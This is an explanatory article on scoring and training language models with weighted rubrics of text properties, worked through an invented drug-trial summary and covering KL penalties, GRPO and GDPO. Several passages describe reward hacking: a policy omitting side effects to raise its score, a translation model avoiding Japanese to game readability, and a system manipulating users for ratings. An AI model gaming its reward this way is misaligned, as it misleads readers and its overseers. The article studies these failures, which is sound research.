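# Replacing a text-generation task with a weighted sum of text properties: when the sum approximates the task

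## What does it mean to replace a writing task with a list of text properties?

Replacing a writing task with a list of text properties means scoring a text on several simpler features, such as accuracy, completeness, length and tone, instead of scoring it as a whole. The sum of those scores then serves as the measure of the text's quality. Developers of language models do this because most writing has no single correct answer to check against. A program can check arithmetic or run code, but no program can determine whether a letter of condolence is good. Developers use the summed scores to compare models, choose among drafts and, increasingly since 2025, train models. This assumes that a text with a high sum is also good by the standard of the original task.

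### One task, four properties

Take a summary of a drug trial, written for patients, of at most 100 words. The task is a real one. EU Regulation 536/2014 obliges the companies behind clinical trials to publish plain-language summaries alongside the technical results, as Doralt, Keohane and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Development of Plain Language Summaries of Clinical Trial Results*, explain. A developer who wants a model to write such summaries might list four properties of a good one:

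- it states the main result;
- the trial record supports every claim in it;
- it uses plain words;
- it stays within 100 words.

Here is a summary of an invented trial, in which every statement is true to the record:

> This study tested a new tablet for people who get migraines often. Four hundred adults took part. Half took the tablet every day for 12 weeks, and the other half took a dummy tablet with no medicine in it. Nobody knew which one they were taking. People on the new tablet had four fewer days with migraine each month than before, while people on the dummy tablet had two fewer. Twenty-four people felt sick on the new tablet, compared with 10 on the dummy tablet. The study did not last long enough to show whether the tablet is safe to take for years.

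It has 106 words, six too many. If we replace the last sentence with "The study showed the tablet is safe to take for years," the new version has 99 words, but its ending is false because a 12-week trial can't show long-term safety. Each version has three of the four properties, so at one point per property they get the same score, 3 out of 4. But a patient would clearly prefer the first version. Six extra words take a few seconds to read, while the false sentence could lead someone to take a drug for years without evidence that it is safe.

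False endings of this sort are fairly common. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three language models write 1,800 trial summaries for patients, health care providers and insurers, with instructions to use only the trial record. One annotator graded 51 of them on six properties, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries scored worst on unsupported claims, with a mean of 1.55, compared with 2.29 for the accuracy of numbers and just over 2.7 for both statistical claims and balanced reporting. With one annotator and so few summaries, the exact means are uncertain, but the gap is wide.

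The properties can also conflict. *FactPICO* (2024), an evaluation of plain-language summaries of medical evidence, found a trade-off between simplicity and factual accuracy. GPT-4 and Llama-2 added more false material than Alpaca, whose summaries raters found more factual throughout. Those models are old now, but where such a trade-off persists, the weights on the properties determine which kind of summary scores best.

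### The parts of the method

The *target* is the original objective, which is how well a text does the task as a whole. Here, that means how well the summary serves a patient. A *text property* is a feature of the finished text that someone can check separately. A *criterion* is the written test for one property, usually a yes-or-no question, and a *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria, often written for one prompt. A *judge*, either a person or another language model, decides whether the text meets each criterion. The *aggregation* is the rule that turns the judge's verdicts into one number, and the *joint objective* is that number, usually a weighted sum. A weighted sum allows *compensation*, which means a text can make up for a failed criterion by meeting others. This is how the false summary scored 3 out of 4. A *holistic judgement* is one overall verdict, given without scoring a list.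 Papers use these terms loosely. Properties are also called axes, dimensions, rules or checklist items, and Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the judge a verifier.

In training, the language model is called the *policy*. It is a probability distribution over texts, so it can produce a different summary each time it is sampled. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This cycle repeats over thousands of prompts and uses only the score, not the target itself. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drew 16 answers per prompt and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. Developers commonly subtract a penalty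 from the score when the policy drifts far from the *base model*, which is the same model before this training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) did so partly to keep the policy's texts similar to those its scoring model had learned from.

### Why assessors split quality into parts

Whole texts are hard to judge even when they are short. When Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries, each under 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the researchers agreed with each other on which was better 73% of the time, while chance would give 50%. For longer texts, cost is the obstacle. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that having people read entire books to write or assess summaries would make each data point over 50 times more expensive than their own method. Other texts,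 such as a survey of a scientific field, require expertise that few assessors have.

A list of criteria lets experts contribute once instead of judging every answer. Gunjal and colleagues require that a judge be able to check each criterion in isolation, without outside context or specialist knowledge, so the expertise goes into writing the criteria. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026). A language model can then apply those criteria to any number of new answers. Most of the expense shifts from judging answers to writing criteria, which Chen and colleagues consider too expensive for experts to do routinely. Many developers therefore have a language model draft the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues did this using reference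 answers.

Disagreements about a single property are also easier to resolve than disagreements about which text is better. If two people disagree about whether the record supports a sentence in a summary, they can check the record. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) relied on this in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* when they trained Sparrow, a chat model at DeepMind. Their raters considered one short rule at a time, worded so that it made sense without the others. For a later checklist method, Chen and colleagues report that human raters agreed with each other substantially more when they had the checklist. Separate scores also show a developer what to fix, as the low score for unsupported claims does in Williams's data.

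But a check can be easy because it leaves out whatever made the task hard. Wu and colleagues gave the example of a model that summarises a whole field of research. Measuring how often its words relate to the topic and how accurate its individual sentences are would be far easier than judging the summary. They warned that such substitute measures usually match the real goal less well.

Wu and colleagues instead divided the work into smaller tasks. They cut a book into chunks, had a model summarise each chunk, and then had it summarise the summaries until one was left. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) had proposed dividing tasks "beyond human scale" in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In their scheme, iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of the model answer them, the person composes a full answer from the replies,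 and the model learns to produce such answers by itself. In both schemes, each smaller task has its own output, and a person or model has to write something new to combine the outputs, whereas a rubric scores features of a single existing text and adds the scores. The two methods can be used together. At each level of the book, Wu and colleagues asked people which of two summaries was better, and a rubric could in principle replace that holistic judgement.

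### From quality axes to prompt-specific rubrics

The word "rubric" comes from educational measurement, where teachers have long graded essays this way. In work on language models, Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters an early and influential list in 2020: coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, each rated from 1 to 7. Overall quality could include the other three "as well as others you feel are important". For comparing summaries, the raters had a longer list, roughly in order of weight. They were told that there were no hard and fast rules for trading one item off against another, and were expected to learn how through practice. The ratings on the four axes were used only for diagnosis, and the reward in training came from the overall comparisons. The prompts in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) define the axes in nearly the same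 words.

In 2022, Constitutional AI used a fixed set of written principles to guide a model's feedback on a chat model's answers. Sparrow, a chat model from the same year, had 23 rules, including "Do not offer financial advice". Glaese and colleagues stressed that the set was not meant to be complete. It did not need to be, because they also rewarded Sparrow for replies that people were predicted to prefer overall.

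From 2025, the lists became specific to each prompt and began to supply the whole reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a shift from criteria fixed before anyone has seen the prompt to criteria that depend on it. For the migraine trial, the general principle would be "be accurate", and the specific criterion would be "states that migraine days fell by four a month with the tablet and by two with the dummy". Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 such items per prompt and label each by importance. Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while avoiding a listed pitfall had a weight of 0.9. They wanted factual correctness to outweigh style, which equal weights cannot ensure.

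### Three meanings of "approximates"

Whether a sum with such weights approximates the target well depends on what the sum is used for. We can add a third summary to the example, the long version without the sentence "Nobody knew which one they were taking." It has 99 words and meets all four criteria. The second column below shows hypothetical marks from a panel of patients and doctors for how good each text is as a whole. The last column uses the weights of Gunjal and colleagues, with the main result and the support for claims as essential, plain words as important and length as optional.

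| Version | Target | Equal weights | Weights by importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Six words too long | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| False ending | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

With equal weights, the joint objective picks *the same best text* as the target but doesn't order the other two. With weights set by importance, it produces *the same ranking* but not *the same scores*, since it gives the false version 0.67 and the panel would give it 0.2. Agreement on scores guarantees agreement on ranking, and agreement on ranking guarantees agreement on the best text, but the converse of each is false.

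Picking one draft out of five requires only the weakest of these. Training requires more than a correct ranking, because a policy is a distribution over texts and training raises its average score. For example, one policy might always write the long version, while another writes the trimmed version 80% of the time and the false version 20% of the time. The first policy has the higher average target score, 0.90 against 0.84, but the second has the higher average weighted sum, 0.93 against 0.90, even though the sum ranks all three texts correctly. For training, the sizes of the gaps between texts must also match, up to a change of scale.

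All three kinds of agreement also hold only for a particular set of texts, so a sum that ranks these three summaries correctly may rank a fourth incorrectly.

### Four ways for the substitution to fail

The tie between the long summary and the false one is a case of the *wrong form*. The list contains the properties that matter and the judge assesses them correctly, but the formula combines the verdicts badly. Better weights help, but they may not be enough for a reader who thinks that no amount of plain wording can make up for a false statement about safety.

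A list can also fail because a property is missing. If the sentence about feeling sick is deleted from the trimmed summary, the remaining 79 words still meet all four criteria and earn full marks under any weights, but they omit the one drawback of the tablet that the trial found. Gaps in real lists are harder to spot. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked lay readers to rate health summaries on nine properties, including simplicity, coherence and informativeness, and tested separately whether the readers had understood them. They added the test because, as they report, *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and Leroy, 2025) had found that readers understood human-written summaries better than those by language models, although they rated the two about equally. A list of sensible-looking ratings can therefore miss whether patients understand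 a summary, which is its purpose.

A judge can also misjudge a property that is on the list. It might accept the false ending as supported because the trial record has a section on safety, without checking what the section contains. Mahmoud and colleagues found such errors, in which the judge credits a text for being on the right topic when the criterion requires a precise claim. They separate these errors from limitations in the rubric's design, which can include both missing properties and a wrong formula. It seems better to keep those two apart, because adding a criterion can fill a gap in the list but doesn't fix a formula that lets good style make up for a falsehood.

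Finally, *optimisation can destroy the agreement* between the score and the target. Christiano and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Their example is user satisfaction, which may be a fair sign of long-term benefit until a system trained to maximise it learns to manipulate users into giving high ratings. In the drug-trial case, suppose that people who write patient summaries nearly always mention side effects. The scores of their summaries could then follow the target closely, even though the rubric omits side effects. But a policy in training earns nothing for mentioning side effects and has a word limit to meet, so it will probably leave them out. The score then rises while the summary gets worse. This is *reward hacking*, in which the optimised score rises while the target stays flat or falls. The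 cause here is a missing property, but a developer who had checked the rubric against ordinary summaries before training would have found nothing wrong with it.

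## How are the properties combined and optimised together?

In training, the joint objective serves as the reward. Each property's influence depends on how the developer computes this reward and how the training algorithm uses it, and can differ a lot from the property's listed weight.

### From verdicts to a reward

In the standard case, the judge returns 1 for each criterion that the text meets and 0 for each one that it fails. The reward is the weighted sum of these verdicts, divided by the total weight:

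reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here sᵢ is the verdict on criterion i and wᵢ is its weight. The migraine summary with the false ending fails only the criterion on supported claims, so when the criteria are weighted by importance it earns 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 2.0 out of a possible 3.0, or 0.67. Gunjal and colleagues divide by the total so that rewards are comparable between prompts with different rubrics. Weights vary between projects. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), for example, uses 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones. Verdicts can also be fractions. In *BalCapRL* (2026), Ye, Saveris and colleagues trained image-captioning models at Apple. One of their scores is the share of a caption's statements that are correct and refer to something visible, and another is the share of a reference caption's content that the new caption covers.

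Negative criteria need more care, because developers write them in two opposite ways. Gunjal and colleagues phrase a pitfall as something to avoid, so a text earns points for avoiding it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the criterion describes the bad behaviour and has a negative weight. The judge answers "true" when the behaviour is present.

Suppose we add a pitfall to the migraine rubric, claiming that the tablet is safe for years, with a weight of 0.9. If the criterion is phrased as something to avoid, the total weight rises to 3.9 and the false summary scores 2.0/3.9 = 0.51. If the pitfall has a negative weight instead, the false summary loses 0.9 points and scores (2.0 − 0.9)/3.0 = 0.37, provided the developer divides by the positive weights only. *MetaRubric* (2026) computes the same score as the negative weight, but with a fixed offset, so that avoiding a pitfall adds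 nothing, committing it subtracts its full weight, and a text that meets every criterion still scores 1. The texts rank in the same order under both conventions, but the gaps between their scores differ. A blank page scores 0.9/3.9 = 0.23 for avoiding the pitfall under the positive phrasing and 0 under the negative one.

### What the training aims at

A policy that training pushed towards this reward alone would end up writing only the highest-scoring texts it could find. Developers can hold it back with a penalty on its distance from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. To compute it, we draw texts from the policy, take for each one the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under the policy than under the base model, and average the results. If every text the policy writes is twice as probable as before, the divergence is log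 2, or about 0.69. Shan and Shao give the typical objective as

average reward − β × KL(policy, base model)

where β sets the price of moving away from the base model.

The optimal policy for this objective has a short formula. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives it, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof. Below, p₀(y) is the base model's probability of a text y, p(y) is the policy's probability of y, and r(y) is the reward.

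1. The reward and the penalty are both averages over the policy's own texts, so the objective equals the average of r(y) − β log[p(y)/p₀(y)].
2. Since r(y) is the same as β log exp(r(y)/β), this equals −β times the average of log[p(y) / (p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
3. Let Z be the sum of p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all texts, and let q(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The probabilities q(y) add up to 1, and the objective becomes β log Z − β KL(p, q).
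4. The term β log Z doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore q.

If the reward is a plain weighted sum, without the division by the total weight, the formula becomes

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp((w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ)/β)

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so each criterion that a text meets multiplies its relative probability by exp(wᵢ/β). With a weight of 1 and β = 0.5, the factor is e², or about 7.4. The factor is the same whatever other criteria the text meets, so in training, gaining one criterion compensates exactly for losing another of equal weight.

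The table applies this to the three migraine summaries, assuming for simplicity that the base model writes only these three and that β is 0.5. The base model's probabilities, in the second column, are invented.

| Version | Base model | Best policy, equal weights | Best policy, weights by importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed | 20% | 65% | 46% |
| Six words too long | 30% | 13% | 38% |
| False ending | 50% | 22% | 16% |

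With equal weights, the long version and the false one have the same score, so they keep the 3-to-5 ratio they had in the base model. Weighting the properties by importance works better, but the false ending still appears in 16% of summaries. Lowering β to 0.1 would reduce that to about 0.01%, but it would also move the policy much further from the base model.

Dividing by the total weight, which is 3.0 in the migraine rubric, means that a criterion with a weight of 1 multiplies the probability by about 1.9 instead of 7.4. In a rubric of 20 equally weighted criteria, the factor is 1.1. Adding criteria without raising β therefore weakens every criterion already in the rubric.

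Training may not reach the target that the formula describes. Some developers also leave out the penalty, as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) does. The best policy then writes only top-scoring texts, and how close the trained policy comes to it depends largely on how long training lasts.

### Conditioning on attributes and setting frequencies

Bayes' rule leads to the same formula. Suppose we want texts with two attributes, a₁ and a₂, such as "accurate" and "plain". If the labels are independent once the text is known, then

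p(y | a₁, a₂) ∝ p₀(y) × P(a₁ | y) × P(a₂ | y)

The base model supplies the prior probability of each text, and each attribute multiplies it by a likelihood. So a criterion with a weight of 1 at β = 0.5 acts like a label that is 7.4 times as likely on texts that meet the criterion as on texts that don't. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) uses this to explain where the KL penalty comes from. It describes training on the penalised reward as an approximate way of updating the base model on evidence about which texts people want.

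This is a soft kind of conditioning, so a rare property stays rare even when its odds rise by a factor of 7.4. Suppose a property is unrelated to the other criteria in the base model's texts. If 10% of those texts have it, the odds rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9, and about 45% of the best policy's texts have it. If 0.1% have it, the share rises only to about 0.7%.

A developer can also choose how often each property should occur and compute the weights from those frequencies. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) presents a method that finds the distribution closest to the base model, in KL divergence, that has the chosen frequencies. For instance, half of all generated biographies should be about women. The resulting distribution has the form above, with the base probability multiplied by an exponential of a weighted sum. In rubric training,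 the developer instead picks the weights and accepts whatever frequencies result. To raise a property from 10% to 50% of texts, for example, the exponential factor for texts with that property must be 9. Such *distributional control* suits properties that only some texts should have. For "the trial record supports every claim", the right frequency is 100%, and no finite weight achieves that if the base model ever writes an unsupported claim.

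### Conflicting properties and the Pareto front

When two properties conflict, no policy can be best at both. A text or policy is on the *Pareto front* if no available alternative is at least as good on every property and better on one. In a typical conflict described by Ye and colleagues, an earlier captioning model, CapRL-3B, gained 12.6 points over its base model on a test of how useful captions are for answering questions about the image, but lost 16.6 points in comparisons of captions against each other. Its captions also became three times as long. The model that Ye and colleagues trained from the same base gained 5.0 points on the first test and 30.2 on the second. Neither model beats the other on both tests, so the choice between them depends on what the captions are for.

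A policy can be on the Pareto front and still be bad at the task. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes to write programs and plotted the programs' correctness against their speed. The smallest model solves only 4% of the problems, but it is on the front because 68% of its correct programs run faster than the reference solutions, the highest share of any model.

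A weighted sum can miss some points on the front, whatever the weights. Suppose there are three possible summaries of a trial. A technical one scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.1 for simplicity, a simplistic one scores 0.1 and 1.0, and a balanced one scores 0.5 on both. All three are on the front. With weights of 0.5 each, the two extremes score 0.55 and the balanced summary scores 0.50. Shifting weight towards either property raises the score of one extreme and leaves the balanced summary at 0.50, so the balanced summary never has the highest weighted sum. This happens whenever the front is not convex, which here means that the balanced summary lies below the straight line between the two extremes. If it scored 0.6 on both properties, it would lie above the line and have the highest weighted sum for any weight on accuracy between about 0.44 and 0.56.

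The matter is less clear-cut for a policy, which can mix different summaries. A policy that writes the technical summary half the time and the simplistic one the other half averages 0.55 on both properties, which is better than the balanced summary on both. If only averages matter, nothing is lost by optimising the weighted sum. But each patient reads only one summary, which would be either hard to read or wrong. The KL penalty reduces this problem. With a weight of 1 on each property and β = 0.5, optimisation lowers the balanced summary's probability relative to each of the other two by a factor of only 1.2, so the policy still writes it if the base model writes it often.

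MuCoCO (Kumar, Malmi, Severyn and Tsvetkov, 2021) avoided the problem by replacing most of the weights with thresholds. It maximised one objective subject to minimum scores on the others, and adjusted the text by gradient steps during generation, without retraining the model. In the example, asking for the most accurate summary with a simplicity of at least 0.4 selects the balanced one. The user has to know what minimum is acceptable, but that is often easier to state than how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in simplicity.

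### How group-relative training treats the properties

Many of the rubric-training projects use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). It compares the texts written for the same prompt, called a group, by computing an *advantage* for each one:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A text becomes more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, so only differences within the group matter. A criterion that all or none of the texts meet does not affect which texts become more probable.

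Every word of a text gets the same advantage, so a good sentence in a poor text loses probability along with the rest. *CriPO* (Xia, Yang et al., 2026) gives an example with four answers and criteria worth 3, 3, 1 and 1 points. The best answer meets both 3-point criteria and nothing else, for 6 points and an advantage of +1.61. Two others each meet one 3-point criterion and the same 1-point criterion, for 4 points and an advantage of −0.23 each. The last meets a single 3-point criterion, for 3 points and an advantage of −1.15. The only two answers that meet a 1-point criterion have negative advantages, so training makes both less probable.

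In their training runs on medical questions, over 25% of prompts had at least one criterion in this position. This is less serious than it sounds, because the algorithm still favours an answer that meets the criterion over an otherwise equal one, so the criterion's weight can still have an effect over many groups. When Xia and colleagues tried to protect the words that satisfied such criteria, the share of affected prompts fell only from 25.1% to 22.7% on medical test questions. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 72.4 on average with their full method, which also teaches the policy criteria that no answer in the group met, compared with 69.1 with GRPO. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for models that work with images, applies each criterion's credit only to the part of the response up to the sentence that supports the judge's verdict.

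A larger problem is that rewards can differ in scale. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai et al., 2025) proves that when rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between each reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second.

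They showed the effect in translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. One model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing no Japanese at all. It rewrote one sentence in simpler English and got 0.99 for readability. On the test set, GRPO raised this model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 and lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini, judging the translations as a whole, preferred them to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. When Ichihara and colleagues divided each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, the figure was 68.8%. Two other models beat their untrained versions even with plain GRPO, at 53.0% and 66.0%, but separate normalisation raised these figures to 88.8% and 76.8%.

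Yes-or-no criteria share one scale, but they vary by different amounts. If a share p of the texts meets a criterion with weight w, its contribution to the sum has a standard deviation of w√(p(1 − p)). In a group of 16 texts, this is 0.24 for an essential criterion with a weight of 1.0 that 15 texts meet, and 0.35 for a criterion with a weight of 0.7 that half of them meet. The less important criterion therefore has more influence on the update from that group. This may be acceptable, since there is less left to learn about a property that nearly every text has.

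### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, identified a further loss of information in GRPO, which can give a text the same advantage for meeting two properties as for meeting one. For example, with two yes-or-no rewards, a group might contain two texts, one of which meets neither property. If the other text meets one property, the sums are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If it meets both, the sums are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71.

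Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding the results. The text that meets one property still gets +0.71, but the text that meets both gets 0.71 twice, or +1.41. GDPO then normalises the totals over the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Ichihara and colleagues had already normalised rewards separately, but without this last step.

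The loss occurs only between groups. If texts with sums of 0, 1 and 2 are in the same group, GRPO ranks them correctly. GDPO doesn't recover everything that GRPO loses. Liu and colleagues give the example of three texts that each meet exactly one of two properties, where GRPO assigns advantages of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, because the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues state otherwise.

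Liu and colleagues compared the methods on calling software tools, on mathematics with a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer, and on programming. The table gives some of the results as percentages. AIME is a mathematics competition for US school students, and CodeContests is a set of programming problems.

| Measure | Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls: accuracy | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
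| Tool calls: correct format | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| AIME: accuracy | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| AIME: answers over the limit | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME: accuracy | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| AIME: answers over the limit | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| CodeContests: tests passed | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 47.3 | 63.2 | 65.8 |

GDPO is ahead of GRPO in every row. In the nine other comparisons of mathematical accuracy with the two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 7B and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, GRPO was ahead in four, by 0.2 to 0.9 points, and level in one. On AIME, both methods made answers much shorter and less accurate than before training.

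It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from recovering the lost information. In the tool-calling task, the reward for correctness ran from −3 to 3 and the reward for format from 0 to 1. GDPO puts them on one scale, which could help for the reason Ichihara and colleagues gave. Liu and colleagues tested another way to tell sums of 1 and 2 apart, by leaving out the division by the standard deviation. Accuracy was then 29.3%, and the model never learned the required format.

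They also found that changing the weights has little effect when one property is much easier to satisfy than another. In the mathematics task, the policy learned to keep within the length limit in about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. This is plausible if little stops the policy from satisfying the easy property, since almost any positive weight is then enough to bring that property close to 100%. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, and raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%. Which property is easier depends on the task. In *SAW* (2026), which trained on tool calls with equal weights, correctness levelled off early while the format score was still changing.

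### Later tests and criticism of GDPO

Two groups confirmed the benefit in other settings. Ye and colleagues report that separate normalisation beat GRPO for image captions, the closest of these tests to a writing task. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, used separate normalisation to train for accuracy and speed together, and found that without it more outputs tied and training was noisier and slower. Their rewards differed in scale as well.

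The results for code in *CorrGRPO* are less favourable to GDPO. With seven rewards, GDPO and GRPO averaged within 0.2 points of each other over four benchmarks at three of four model sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at the largest. Hu and colleagues got better averages at all four sizes, 0.8 to 4.2 points above GRPO, with a method that keeps the weighted sum and changes only the number it divides by. So at least some of the benefit can be had without changing the properties' relative weights within a group.

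*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, is more negative. None of four GDPO variants beat a reward that gave credit for secondary properties only when the answer was correct. One variant was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the result reflects those implementations as much as the idea. The paper's diagnosis, that normalising every reward removes the priority correctness had over the other properties, is still worth attention.

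*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO in effect replaces each weight wₖ with wₖ/σₖ(x), where σₖ(x) is the standard deviation of reward k among the texts for prompt x. The effective weights therefore change from prompt to prompt. In a group of 16 texts, a criterion that only one text meets has about twice the effective weight of a criterion that eight texts meet, if their nominal weights are equal.

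Ye and colleagues argue against GRPO by proving that it can't distinguish two captions with the same total reward, however different their scores on the separate properties. But if the developer wants to maximise the weighted sum, two texts with the same sum should get the same advantage. GDPO separates them by optimising a different sum. That may well be a better objective, but a developer who chose the weights carefully has reason to object. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) makes a related criticism, that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly and lets conflicting properties pull the model in different directions.

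Overlapping properties distort the weights under either method. If a rubric has both "is accurate" and "contains no unsupported claims", and the judge gives the same verdict on both, the property counts twice. With β = 0.5, a weight of 1 each and no division by the total weight, its factor in the best policy is 55 instead of 7.4. Olaleye and colleagues tried to remove such overlap by decorrelating the rewards before adding them. With three or four rewards, the reward in training was almost 4% higher than with GDPO, but accuracy on new tasks was no better with three and slightly worse with four. When two rewards were nearly identical, the decorrelation gave the one with the smaller weight a negative weight, so the policy learned to do badly on it, and the score for correct format fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Merging duplicate criteria by hand seems safer.

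Separate normalisation can also magnify judging errors in long rubrics. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies noise in the updates. If a judge wrongly passes one text out of 16 on some criterion, that criterion has a small standard deviation, and normalising it separately gives the error about twice the influence of an equally weighted criterion that half the texts pass.

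## When is a weighted sum the right form?

Even if training gave every criterion exactly its listed weight, a weighted sum could still be the wrong formula for the target. How much harm this does depends largely on which texts the policy can write.

### When one text can meet every criterion

In the easiest case, all positive weights lead to the same best texts. This case rests on three assumptions:

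- the target depends only on the verdicts, so two texts with the same verdicts are equally good;
- a text never gets worse by meeting one more criterion;
- at least one available text meets every criterion.

To prove the claim, we can take the verdicts of any text that fails some criteria and change the failures to passes one at a time. The target never falls along the way, so no text is better than one that meets every criterion. With positive weights, a text that fails any criterion also has a lower sum than one that meets them all. The texts with the highest sum are therefore exactly those that meet every criterion, and these are among the best by the target.

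The proof doesn't require the target to be a sum, which is why the trimmed migraine summary came first under both sets of weights even though the panel's marks didn't follow either set. The proof doesn't establish the order of the other two summaries.

"Available" has to mean available to the policy. A model without access to the trial record can't reliably state the main result, and a limit of 30 words may leave no room for the result, the side effects and the length of the trial. When not everything fits, the weights determine what the summary leaves out. With the weights of Gunjal and colleagues, four optional points are worth 1.2 and one essential point is worth 1.0, so a summary can score higher by dropping the main result to make room for four minor details, and a rubric of 20 items allows many such exchanges.

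If one text meets all the criteria that another meets and at least one more, it has the higher sum under any positive weights. The weights therefore matter only for choosing among texts on the Pareto front, those that no other text beats in this way. This front can be small. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a dispute in Denver over which bullet the police should use. Policymakers could not agree on weights for stopping an attacker, injuring the person hit and endangering bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the bullets on all three, and only eight were on the Pareto front. The bullet chosen using equal weights stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to cause serious injury. The experts' ratings for injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights effectively counted harm twice.

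During much of its training, a policy writes texts that fail some criterion, and with a KL penalty it never stops writing them. So the ranking of imperfect texts also matters.

### What a correct ranking requires

Economists studied the same problem in the 1960s for bundles of goods instead of texts. A set of properties is *preferentially independent* of the rest if the preference between two texts that differ only in those properties doesn't depend on the values of the other properties. *Mutual preferential independence* means that this holds for every set of properties. In the migraine summary, for example, a reader who prefers a supported but technical text to a plain but unsupported one when both are within the word limit must also prefer it when both exceed the limit, and vice versa.

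Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) covers this case as "independent factors", and Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970) sets out the resulting theorem. If at least three properties matter and the reader can compare all combinations of them, mutual preferential independence and some technical conditions guarantee that some sum ranks every combination correctly. With only two properties, the theorem requires a stronger condition than mutual preferential independence.

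Fishburn gives an everyday example of a failure of independence. Someone who will have chicken tomorrow prefers steak tonight, and someone who will have steak tomorrow prefers chicken tonight, so neither dish has a fixed value. Terminology in a patient summary behaves similarly. Calling the drug "the tablet" in the second paragraph is better if the first paragraph did so, and worse if the first paragraph called it "the medicine". No weights on the two word choices can express this, but a developer can replace the two properties with one criterion, "uses the same name for the drug throughout".

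The technical conditions are a problem for rubrics because they require, roughly, that a change in one property can always be offset exactly by a change in another. Yes-or-no criteria don't allow adjustments that fine, and Gonzales, in work on relaxing these conditions, notes that the standard theory excludes discrete variables for this reason. On a finite set of combinations, a target can rise with every property even though no sum ranks the combinations in the same order. In Fishburn's example, x takes the values 1, 2 and 3, y takes the values 1, 3 and 5, and the target is xy + xʸ. The combinations (2, 1) and (1, 3) are both worth 4, while (1, 5) and (3, 1) are both worth 6. If a sum ranked the combinations as the target does, adding these two equalities would make (2, 5) and (3, 3) equal as well, but they are worth 42 and 36.

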